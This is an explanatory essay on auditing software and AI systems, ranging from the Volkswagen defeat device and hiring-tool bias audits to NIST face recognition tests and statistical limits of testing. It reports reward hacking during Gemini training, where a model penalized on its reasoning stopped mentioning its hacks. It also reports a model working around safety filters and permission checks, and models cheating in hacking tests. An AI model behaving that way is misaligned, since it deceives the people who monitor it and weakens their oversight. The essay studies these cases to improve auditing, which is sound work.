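Kroll and colleagues write that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reached patients because officials relied on the manufacturer's safety claims. They count six accidents and three deaths. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within seconds. The program was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction, so the machine fired with the wrong setup. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist and the operator discovered that it depended on how fast the operator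 typed.

An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The program added one to a counter on each pass through a setup routine, and on every 256th pass the counter rolled over to zero, which made the program skip a safety check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine could fire with its parts in the wrong position. Realistic use in a hospital exposed the typing fault, but a tester would have needed great luck to find the counter fault. Someone who reads the code with overflow in mind can easily see it.

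The code was only partly responsible for the Therac-25 accidents. The machine lacked an earlier model's mechanical safety devices, which could prevent an overdose even when the software failed. The investigators also blamed overconfidence among engineers and operators, who failed to recognize the problem even after several accidents.

Outside experts examined Toyota's source code after complaints that its cars accelerated on their own. In a 2007 crash, a 2005 Camry kept accelerating although the driver tried both the foot brake and the hand brake. The passenger died and the driver was seriously injured. NASA engineers checked the Camry's source code against MISRA-C, a coding standard for software in cars, and counted 7,134 violations. Michael Barr, a software specialist, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University later counted 81,514. According to Dorobantu and colleagues in Borchert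 and Winters, the two experts' testimony convinced a jury that the software was defective and that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of the victims' rights.

The counts are weaker evidence of danger than their size suggests. A violation is a place where the code breaks a rule of good practice, such as by leaving out brackets that would make a condition harder to misread, and many such lines run correctly. A reviewer who checks more rules or more files will get a higher total, so Barr and Koopman did not necessarily find eleven times as much danger as NASA. Neither total identifies a line that opened a throttle. NASA counted thousands of violations but found no software fault that explained the reports of runaway cars.

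The counts are better evidence of recklessness than of the crash's cause, because they show how far the code departed from a standard meant to prevent mistakes. Barr gave more useful evidence about the cause when he described how the failure of a single task in the car's computer could leave the throttle open after the driver released the pedal. This showed that software could have caused the crash, but the jury had to infer that it did.

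### Volkswagen's defeat device

Regulators used to measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) argue that this standardized black-box testing gave manufacturers an opportunity to cheat. A diesel car's computer must sometimes sacrifice performance or efficiency to keep emissions down, so a manufacturer benefits if the emission controls work fully only during the test.

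Researchers at West Virginia University instead measured emissions on the road. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The researchers did not need the code to discover this, but Volkswagen could still blame technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a supposed fix. It admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that recognizes a test and changes the car's behavior, only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015.

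Felix Domke, an independent researcher, then showed how the deception worked. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), Domke describes buying a similar engine computer on eBay for about 150 euros to get its firmware, the compiled program that the computer runs. Domke found the path through the program that caused the cheating and the exact conditions that triggered it. While the car followed the European test schedule, it injected an acceptable amount of a fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides, but the dose dropped as soon as the car left the schedule. The function that recognized the test, named "acoustic function", monitored the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, among other things.

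Domke joined Contag and colleagues to build a static analysis tool that automatically searched for known defeat devices. According to *How They Did It*, they examined about 900 firmware images and detected a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. They also found a separate type in Fiat Chrysler cars. Once the team knew what to look for, it could check hundreds of firmware versions without driving a car.

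The word "potential" matters because carmakers enabled the code by entering specific parameters, according to a news release from UC San Diego. An analyst who finds the code must also check the settings to know whether a particular car used it. In the release, researcher Kirill Levchenko says that laboratory testing on rollers "is just not enough anymore". Road tests would partly answer that complaint, since they had already shown that the cars broke the limit. Analysis of the code also showed the mechanism, the conditions under which it operated and the number of affected versions, which made innocent explanations much less plausible.

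None of these researchers needed Volkswagen to hand over its source code, because every car contained a compiled copy. A chatbot or credit scoring system runs on the developer's servers, so its customers don't receive a copy. If the developer refuses to share the source code, an auditor has no compiled version to examine instead.

### Why a training script says so little

The defeat device consisted of conditions that programmers had written, and an analyst could find them. Programmers do not write the corresponding conditions in a learned model. A much simplified training script looks like this:

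```
records = load(data_file)
model = new_model(settings)
repeat many times:
    batch = choose_some(records)
    guesses = model(batch.inputs)
    error = compare(guesses, batch.outcomes)
    model.weights = model.weights - step * slope(error)
save(model.weights)
```

In each round, the model predicts the outcomes of some old cases and the script measures the error. The slope function calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The script then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

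The bank could use this script for its loan scorer, and a hospital could use the same script, with other settings, to look for tumors in scans. An auditor who reads the script learns that it fits a model to recorded outcomes, but not whether the penalty for a missed payment will be 40 or 25, because that depends on the data file. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a reviewer learns very little about such a system from its source code, because the code shows the learning method and not the rule it produced.

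An outsider can learn only part of how X's recommendation system works from the code the company published in 2026. Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised on January 10 to release the code within seven days and to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, PPC Land reports. The first release came on January 20. According to the documentation, the system gathers posts from accounts a user follows, adds posts that a learned model finds elsewhere, and uses a Grok-based model to rank them all.

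In an update dated May 15, X (2026) added a "runnable end-to-end inference pipeline", which is code that carries out the whole process of producing recommendations with a trained model. This improves on the 2023 release, which outsiders could not run. An analyst can use the pipeline to follow a post through each stage and look for written rules that remove or promote it. But the final ranking depends on the weights loaded into the pipeline, so an experiment shows how X's own feed treats a post only if those weights match the ones X uses.

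Readers of Twitter's 2023 code could find the line that doubled or quadrupled the scores of tweets from paying subscribers. If a model now learned to favor subscribers from users' past behavior, the preference would be in its weights, and no such line would exist. Reading the newer code could rule out a written boost for subscribers, but an auditor would have to test the model to find a learned one.

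### A fault in the training code

Training code can nevertheless contain mistakes that matter a great deal, and an example from Google shows how hard they can be to notice from outside. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes a model earns a high score through a shortcut, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the software it checks. Researchers call this reward hacking.

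A developer might therefore subtract a penalty whenever the final answer relies on a shortcut. An invented version of the scoring code shows how this can go wrong:

```
reasoning, answer = model(task)
reward = quality(answer) - penalty(reasoning + answer)
```

The developer meant to penalize only the answer, but the last pair of brackets also includes the reasoning. The model can now avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

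Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

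In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacks in the affected run, although that run was small and did not involve a production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

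An auditor who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving. A reviewer of the training data might have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in how the program scored the attempts. Someone who read the scoring code could have spotted the fault before training began. But reading the code could not have shown how much harm the fault did, so Google had to study the model's outputs and compare two runs.

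Other developers have made similar mistakes. The AI safety group Redwood Research criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the affected models through their reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. This result is a reason not to assume that every such fault does serious damage. Still, an outside auditor who could see neither the training code nor records of its operation would be unlikely to discover one.

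### Questions that only code answers well

With the code for the version under audit, and the settings that go with it, an auditor can answer several questions that other evidence usually leaves open:

- Did programmers write a branch that acts only in rare conditions, such as a certain order of coins or a laboratory emissions test? (A learned model can have a similar trigger in its weights, where reading the code will not reveal it.)
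- Did someone program the behavior on purpose? Names, comments and earlier versions of the code are often good evidence of this, and internal emails may be better.
- Which information about a person can reach the model? Yoo accepts that disclosure would at least reveal the direct use of race, gender or religion, though not of neutral stand-ins for them.
- What did the training code reward and penalize, and which parts of the model's output did it score?
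- Does every route to the model pass through the safety filter? Someone who tests the public website may never learn of another route that skips it.
- What happens to blank fields, mixed units and counters that overflow?
- Which events does the system record? Logs contain only what programmers decided to save, and Kroll and colleagues warn that somebody can rewrite them afterwards.

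## How does an audit tied to the context of use work?

A contextual audit starts from a particular use of an AI system, such as an employer's use of a hiring tool. Whether the tool turns away more women than men, and whether recruiters ever overrule it, depends on who applies and what the employer does with the results, so an auditor could not learn either from the source code. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a paper by four British regulators, explains that a regulator cares about the whole process behind a decision, including any human review, as well as the algorithm.

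### From a legal duty to a measurable claim

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications a year for jobs in its warehouse and its office. A vendor's tool scores each application, and recruiters read only those above a cut-off. An auditor could proceed in six steps:

1. Describe the use and the people it affects. The auditor finds out which jobs the tool covers, who applies, what recruiters see on their screens and what happens to an application below the cut-off.
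2. Turn each legal duty or possible harm into a claim that evidence could prove wrong. "The tool is fair" is too vague to test, but "women pass at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men" can fail.
3. Choose the population, the metric and the threshold. Here they might be last year's applicants to this retailer, the share who pass the cut-off, and a ratio of 0.8 between the sexes.
4. Gather evidence from the tool, the records and the staff.
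5. Report the results with the version of the tool, the dates, the number of people and any gaps in the data.
6. Repeat the audit after updates. Many models learn from new data every week or even every day, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that earlier results may not hold after retraining.

The retailer's audit might contain these claims:

| Duty or harm | Claim to test | Evidence |
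|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of women and men | Women pass at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men | A year of applications and results |
| Rejection for trivial reasons | A different file format moves the score by no more than 2 points | Copies of the same application |
| Human review in name only | Recruiters catch 9 in 10 plainly wrong scores | A trial with wrong scores planted in it |
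| A score unrelated to the work | People with higher scores do better in the job | Performance reviews after a year |

An auditor who chooses the numbers in the middle column after seeing the results can make almost any tool pass. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) mentions the related risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the most flattering figures. Writing the choices down in advance makes this harder.

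### Where the evidence comes from

An auditor can gather the simplest evidence by sending applications to the tool and recording the scores. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) explains that an auditor with access only to the model must make up inputs, while one who has real inputs can compare results across groups. To check whether the predictions were right, the auditor also needs records of what happened afterwards.

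Matched test cases are pairs of queries, such as 500 pairs of job applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's first name. Suppose the tool treats 470 pairs alike, advances only the man in 22 and advances only the woman in 8. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6 percent of the time, so the test gives fairly good evidence that the names affect the results. But women's real applications may differ from men's in other ways, such as career breaks, and a tool that penalizes career breaks could still pass this test.

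User logs show how people use a system. If recruiters open applications in order of score and stop after 20, the effective cut-off is twentieth place, even if the settings file specifies a different one. Auditors who cannot get logs sometimes simulate users. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority built digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing online gambling ads, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

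Outcome records show whether a prediction came true. In hiring, these records have the same gap as the bank's loan records, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer can narrow the gap by interviewing a small random sample of low scorers, although this takes up recruiters' time.

Interviews and observation reveal things that nobody recorded. A company may instruct recruiters to treat the score as advice, while an auditor sitting beside them sees that they never open a low-scoring application. In what the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls a governance audit, an auditor can examine how far a human overseer questions a system's recommendations. The overseer may behave differently when watched, so the auditor should check the observed behavior against the logs.

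Most of this evidence shows that a problem exists but not why. The regulators therefore suggest that testing inputs and outputs can come before a deeper technical audit of data, code and methods.

### A hiring tool and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retailer, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The selection rates are 20 percent and 15 percent, so the impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

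American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this threshold is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can often defend a lower ratio by showing that the selection criterion is job-related and necessary to the business. A ratio above 0.8 also does not rule out discrimination.

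The ratio of 0.75 is a fact about last year's applicants. As an estimate of how the tool will treat future applicants, it is uncertain, because a different 2,000 people would have given a somewhat different result. The usual calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.098

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.62 to 0.91.

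The interval includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot be confident that the tool's long-run ratio is below four-fifths. But it does not include 1, and if the tool passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise only about 3 times in 1,000. Calling the result "inconclusive" would be correct about the threshold but would hide good evidence that the pass rates differ.

If the selection rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about 9,000 applicants of each sex for the whole interval to fall below the 0.8 threshold. A small employer may never have that many, and audits of rare failures can need far larger samples.

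More context might change the conclusion altogether. Suppose the auditor separates the two jobs:

| Job | Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Office | 50 of 500 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.75 |

Within each job, the tool passes men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because more women applied for the office job, where the tool passes fewer people. The retailer may still want to know why so few women apply to the warehouse, but it would not find out by changing the tool. Combined figures can also hide a gap, for example when one department favors men and another favors women.

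Missing information can matter as much as sample size. Suppose another 200 applicants left the question about sex blank and the auditor does not know how many of them passed. If all 200 were women, the women's selection rate would be 150 / 1,200 = 12.5 percent if none of them passed and 350 / 1,200 = 29 percent if all of them did. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could range from 0.63 to 1.46. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds for real audits this way. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the bounds show the worst case.

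### NIST's face recognition tests

The NIST tests that CCIA cited show how much an auditor can measure without source code. Developers submit working face recognition software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, describes the benchmarks as "black box" and "IP-protecting". Developers take part willingly, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports more than 350 algorithms in one of the tests.

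That test covers one-to-one verification, in which software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. NIST also tests one-to-many search, in which software looks for a person in a database of faces, called a gallery. Search software can miss someone who is in the gallery or raise a false alarm by matching a stranger to someone in it. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so an error rate means little without the threshold.

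Leading algorithms are now very accurate under good conditions. In the June 2026 presentation, Grother reports adding a 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. The searches ranked it first even when they used a later photograph taken in full profile. In August, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its software had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search benchmark.

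Accuracy still varies between groups of people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which the software searches a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs of roughly 350,000 adults, using about 858,000 better photographs from application offices. NIST sorts people by sex and by four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity because it has no direct record of ethnicity. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery produce a false alarm.

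At that threshold, one algorithm produced around 400 false alarms in 1,000 searches for East Asian women, about 200 times the rate for East European women. Some of the difference arises because the gallery contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which creates more chances for a false match. NIST divides by the number of people in each group to get an approximate rate per comparison, and this still leaves a difference of about sixtyfold. Another algorithm kept every group's false alarm rate within three times that of East European women. A buyer can use these results to choose the second algorithm without knowing how either works.

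NIST's black-box tests reveal less about causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that false alarm differences can arise when the training images contain too few people from a group. A tester who sees only scores cannot confirm that this happened in a particular product.

Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are better than those in real use. NIST concedes that it does not have images with every possible defect, but replies that the large differences in false alarms appear even with good photographs, so poor ones are not needed to reveal them. The criticism is stronger for misses, because bad lighting and awkward camera angles make software miss people, and can affect some groups more than others.

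The tests also leave out the people who use the software. In many police investigations, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, no matter how weak the resemblance is. If the suspect is not in the database, all eight are wrong, and only a human reviewer can prevent a false accusation. Grother says people find it hard to compare photographs of unfamiliar faces, and cites the arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after incorrect matches. An audit of police face recognition would have to test the reviewers, the cameras and the rules for making an arrest as well as the algorithm.

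### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A system can predict its target accurately and still harm people because the target is a poor substitute for what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for extra care if their risk scores were in the top 3 percent.

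The researchers compared the scores with health records. At the program's cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Blood pressure, diabetes control and other medical measurements showed similar gaps, so the result probably didn't come from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. An algorithm that predicts cost will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

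To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. A target that combined health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

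This is stronger evidence about causes than NIST's tests provide, but the researchers needed more access to get it: real patients' scores, medical records and costs, and knowledge of what the algorithm predicted. Queries alone would not have shown that patients with equal scores were not equally ill. Reading the training code could have shown that the algorithm predicted cost, but not that cost understated Black patients' needs.

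### New York City's mandatory bias audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

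For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, as in the retailer's example, but compares each group with the one selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may break others.

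*Local Law 144* (2023) argues that the median test cannot reliably detect bias, and shows it failing on real recruitment data. In a hypothetical case, a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only them, no woman gets an interview.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An investigator cannot tell from outside whether a missing report or notice is unlawful. Some employers may not have used such tools, and those that did could decide that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the tools outside the definition.

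Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published up to early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real candidates, and 16 percent used test data. In one audit that used test data, a random number function generated the applicants' scores, so the results had little to do with how the tool treats people.

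Even when an audit used real data, the data often came from other employers. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share results. In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not identify the job the employer used the tool for. Under those conditions, the retailer's auditor could not have separated warehouse applicants from office applicants.

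Of the 116 audits, 53 percent reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In an earlier analysis of 13 reports, 96 percent of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many tools discriminate. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

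The city's enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Those 17 cases are unproven, but the difference is too large to attribute to a few borderline cases. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

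The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Demonstrations would let inspectors see how an employer uses a score, which a table of ratios cannot show.

Local Law 144 is poor evidence against contextual audits in general, because it let auditors leave out so much of the context. It is better evidence of what happens when a law requires an audit but lets the people who pay for it decide its scope. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Illinois amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026, instead require employers to give notice about their use of AI and prohibit discriminatory uses of it in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Under such a rule, a regulator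 can act on a discriminatory result even if an employer has paid for a favorable audit.

### Does an audit need a standard?

The software association BSA opposes third-party audits of AI models. *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation* (Ng, 2024) quotes BSA senior vice president Aaron Cooper as saying, "Until there's a standard to audit against, an audit wouldn't have any meaning." BSA wanted companies to carry out impact assessments instead, examining the risks of their own systems and taking steps to reduce them.

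The objection has some support from regulators. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum wrote in 2022 that an audit without agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance. If one auditor of the retailer's tool combines the jobs and another separates them, the first will report a ratio of 0.75 and the second a ratio of 1. Both calculations are correct, but a customer who sees only one report will not know that the other was possible.

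Several standards now cover different parts of the problem. For biometric systems such as face recognition, ISO/IEC 19795-1 defines error rates and ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers differences between groups. NIST uses two summary measures that the 2024 standard requires. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 8 errors per thousand, the geometric mean is about 1.7 and the measure is about 4.8. Testers who follow the standard will calculate the same figure from the same data, but somebody still has to decide whether 4.8 is acceptable at an airport or a football stadium.

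General AI standards deal mostly with how organizations work. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for a company's system of managing AI, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone measuring how its hiring tool treats women, because the certificate covers the management system and not each product. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements partly because the technical standards for the Act were delayed.

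BSA's objection is therefore weaker for face recognition than it was in 2024, but it is still reasonable for certifying a hiring tool, because no general standard sets a pass mark for that. BSA goes too far, though, in calling an audit without a standard meaningless. Obermeyer and co-authors had no AI standard to follow, yet they found a fault that the manufacturer confirmed and helped to reduce. They needed only a clear claim, that patients with equal scores should be about equally ill, and data that could show it was false.

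An auditor can also build criteria from a law. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does this for Local Law 144 and adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the required statistics, because numbers alone may miss some of the ways a tool causes harm. The impact assessments that BSA prefers also need criteria, because a company that assesses itself must decide which harms count and how much risk to accept, and it has more reason than an outsider to be lenient.

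### Why a pass in one setting does not carry over

A standard would not make an audit result valid everywhere, since the result also depends on the people and conditions in the test. Volkswagen's cars passed in the laboratory and failed on the road because programmers had set them up to do so, but products designed without any intent to deceive can also give different results in different places.

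An employer's choice of cut-off can change whether a tool passes an audit. Suppose a hiring tool scores women a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men on average, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve. An employer that passes half of the men will pass 42 percent of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. An employer that passes 5 percent of the men will pass about 3.3 percent of the women, for a ratio of 0.65. The tool meets the four-fifths rule at the first employer and fails it at the second, even with the same kind of applicants.

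In face recognition, the number of false alarms also depends on the gallery, the database of faces being searched. NIST gives an example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has a probability of about 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.2 of producing a false alarm, compared with 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.008 for a man. An operator who searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, none of them in the gallery, should expect about 200 false alarms for women and 8 for men.

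If another operator used the same software with the same number of men in its database but only 200 women, it should expect about 2 false alarms for women and 8 for men, so men would now have the higher rate. NIST therefore warns that its false alarm results can be used to compare algorithms on its own gallery but do not predict rates on other galleries.

People's age can also change the result. Grother presents a test of a Clearview AI algorithm in which the gallery contained photographs of young teenagers. Ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of the girls and 22.3 percent of the boys. The algorithms in these tests were most accurate for people who had been added to the gallery between the ages of 30 and 60, so a result for middle-aged travelers would poorly predict accuracy in a search for missing children.

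Some measurements from one setting can still be useful in another. An operator that knows how often the software confuses people within each group can combine those rates with the number of people from each group in its own gallery to estimate false alarms, as in the example above. This does not work for algorithms that search without comparing the face to every entry separately, or that adjust their scores to the gallery. NIST recommends testing the system in its actual setting, for instance by running a large batch of searches offline, and setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms. An employer could similarly test a hiring tool by rescoring last year's applications for its own jobs, at its own cut-off, before relying on the vendor's audit.

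## How much can such tests prove about robustness and risk controls?

If an auditor tests a chatbot with 10,000 questions that customers actually ask and it never gives a harmful answer, the result is evidence that the chatbot is safe, but it isn't proof.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Let p be the share of all uses in which the system fails. One randomly chosen test shows no failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all show no failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the largest p that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time:

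(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
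|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The chatbot's 10,000 clean tests are thus compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 harmful answers a day. A single failure in those tests would raise the upper limit to about 4,700 a day. For the retailer's hiring tool, which scores 2,000 applications a year, 10,000 clean tests would put the upper limit below one expected failure a year, so how much testing is enough depends on how heavily people use the system.

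When Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, an auditor who ran 1,000 tests would miss the problem about nine times out of ten, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

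### When the bound fails

The 3/n calculation assumes that the auditor draws the tests at random from the system's real uses, that the tests are independent, that the auditor recognizes every failure, and that nothing changes afterwards.

Tests are often not independent because they are written from templates. If the 10,000 questions are 100 questions each worded 100 ways, and the chatbot treats all wordings of a question alike, the auditor has only 100 independent tests. The limit then rises to 3 percent, or 300,000 failures a day.

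If an automated grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6,000 a day. Grading is hard partly because a grader that checks only the final answer may count a cheat as a success. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported finding cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking skills.

Even a random sample may include too few unusual inputs to show how reliably the chatbot handles them. Suppose one message in 1,000 mixes two languages. The 10,000 tests will include about ten such messages, and if the chatbot handles all ten well, it could still fail on 26 percent of them in use (3/n is too rough an approximation for so few tests). If the auditor's sample excluded these messages, the tests would put no upper limit on their failure rate, and the chatbot could fail on all 10,000 that arrive each day. The auditor can fix this by testing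 3,000 mixed-language messages separately, but only after realizing that customers write them.

Hostile users make the calculation even less reliable because they do not choose inputs at random. The failure rate among ordinary customers therefore does not show how often a hostile user can make the chatbot fail. Even if only one message in a billion causes a failure, a person who finds that message can send it repeatedly and get a failure every time.

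A test result may not hold once conditions change. AISI recommends testing again when a developer connects a model to new tools such as web search, adapts it to a specialized field or lets it handle longer texts. Outside discoveries, such as a newly published way around the safeguards, can also make an old result obsolete.

### A robustness guarantee from queries alone

An auditor can get a mathematical guarantee against one kind of hostile change without seeing the code or the weights. An attacker can often alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image classifier gives a different answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) presented a method proven to rule this out within a certain distance of the original photograph.

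Their method makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier will then give the same answer for every altered photograph within the distance

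R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. A distance of 1.0 could mean that one pixel changes by 255 brightness steps, the full range, or that 1,000 pixels change by 8 steps each.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90 percent of the noisy copies get the label "dog" while 10 percent get "wolf". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

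This works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and altering the photograph moves the whole cloud. If 90 percent of the cloud is on the "dog" side, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary 1.28σ = 0.64 from the center, with "wolf" everywhere beyond it. Moving the center to that boundary would leave half the cloud on each side, so "dog" keeps its majority after any shorter move.

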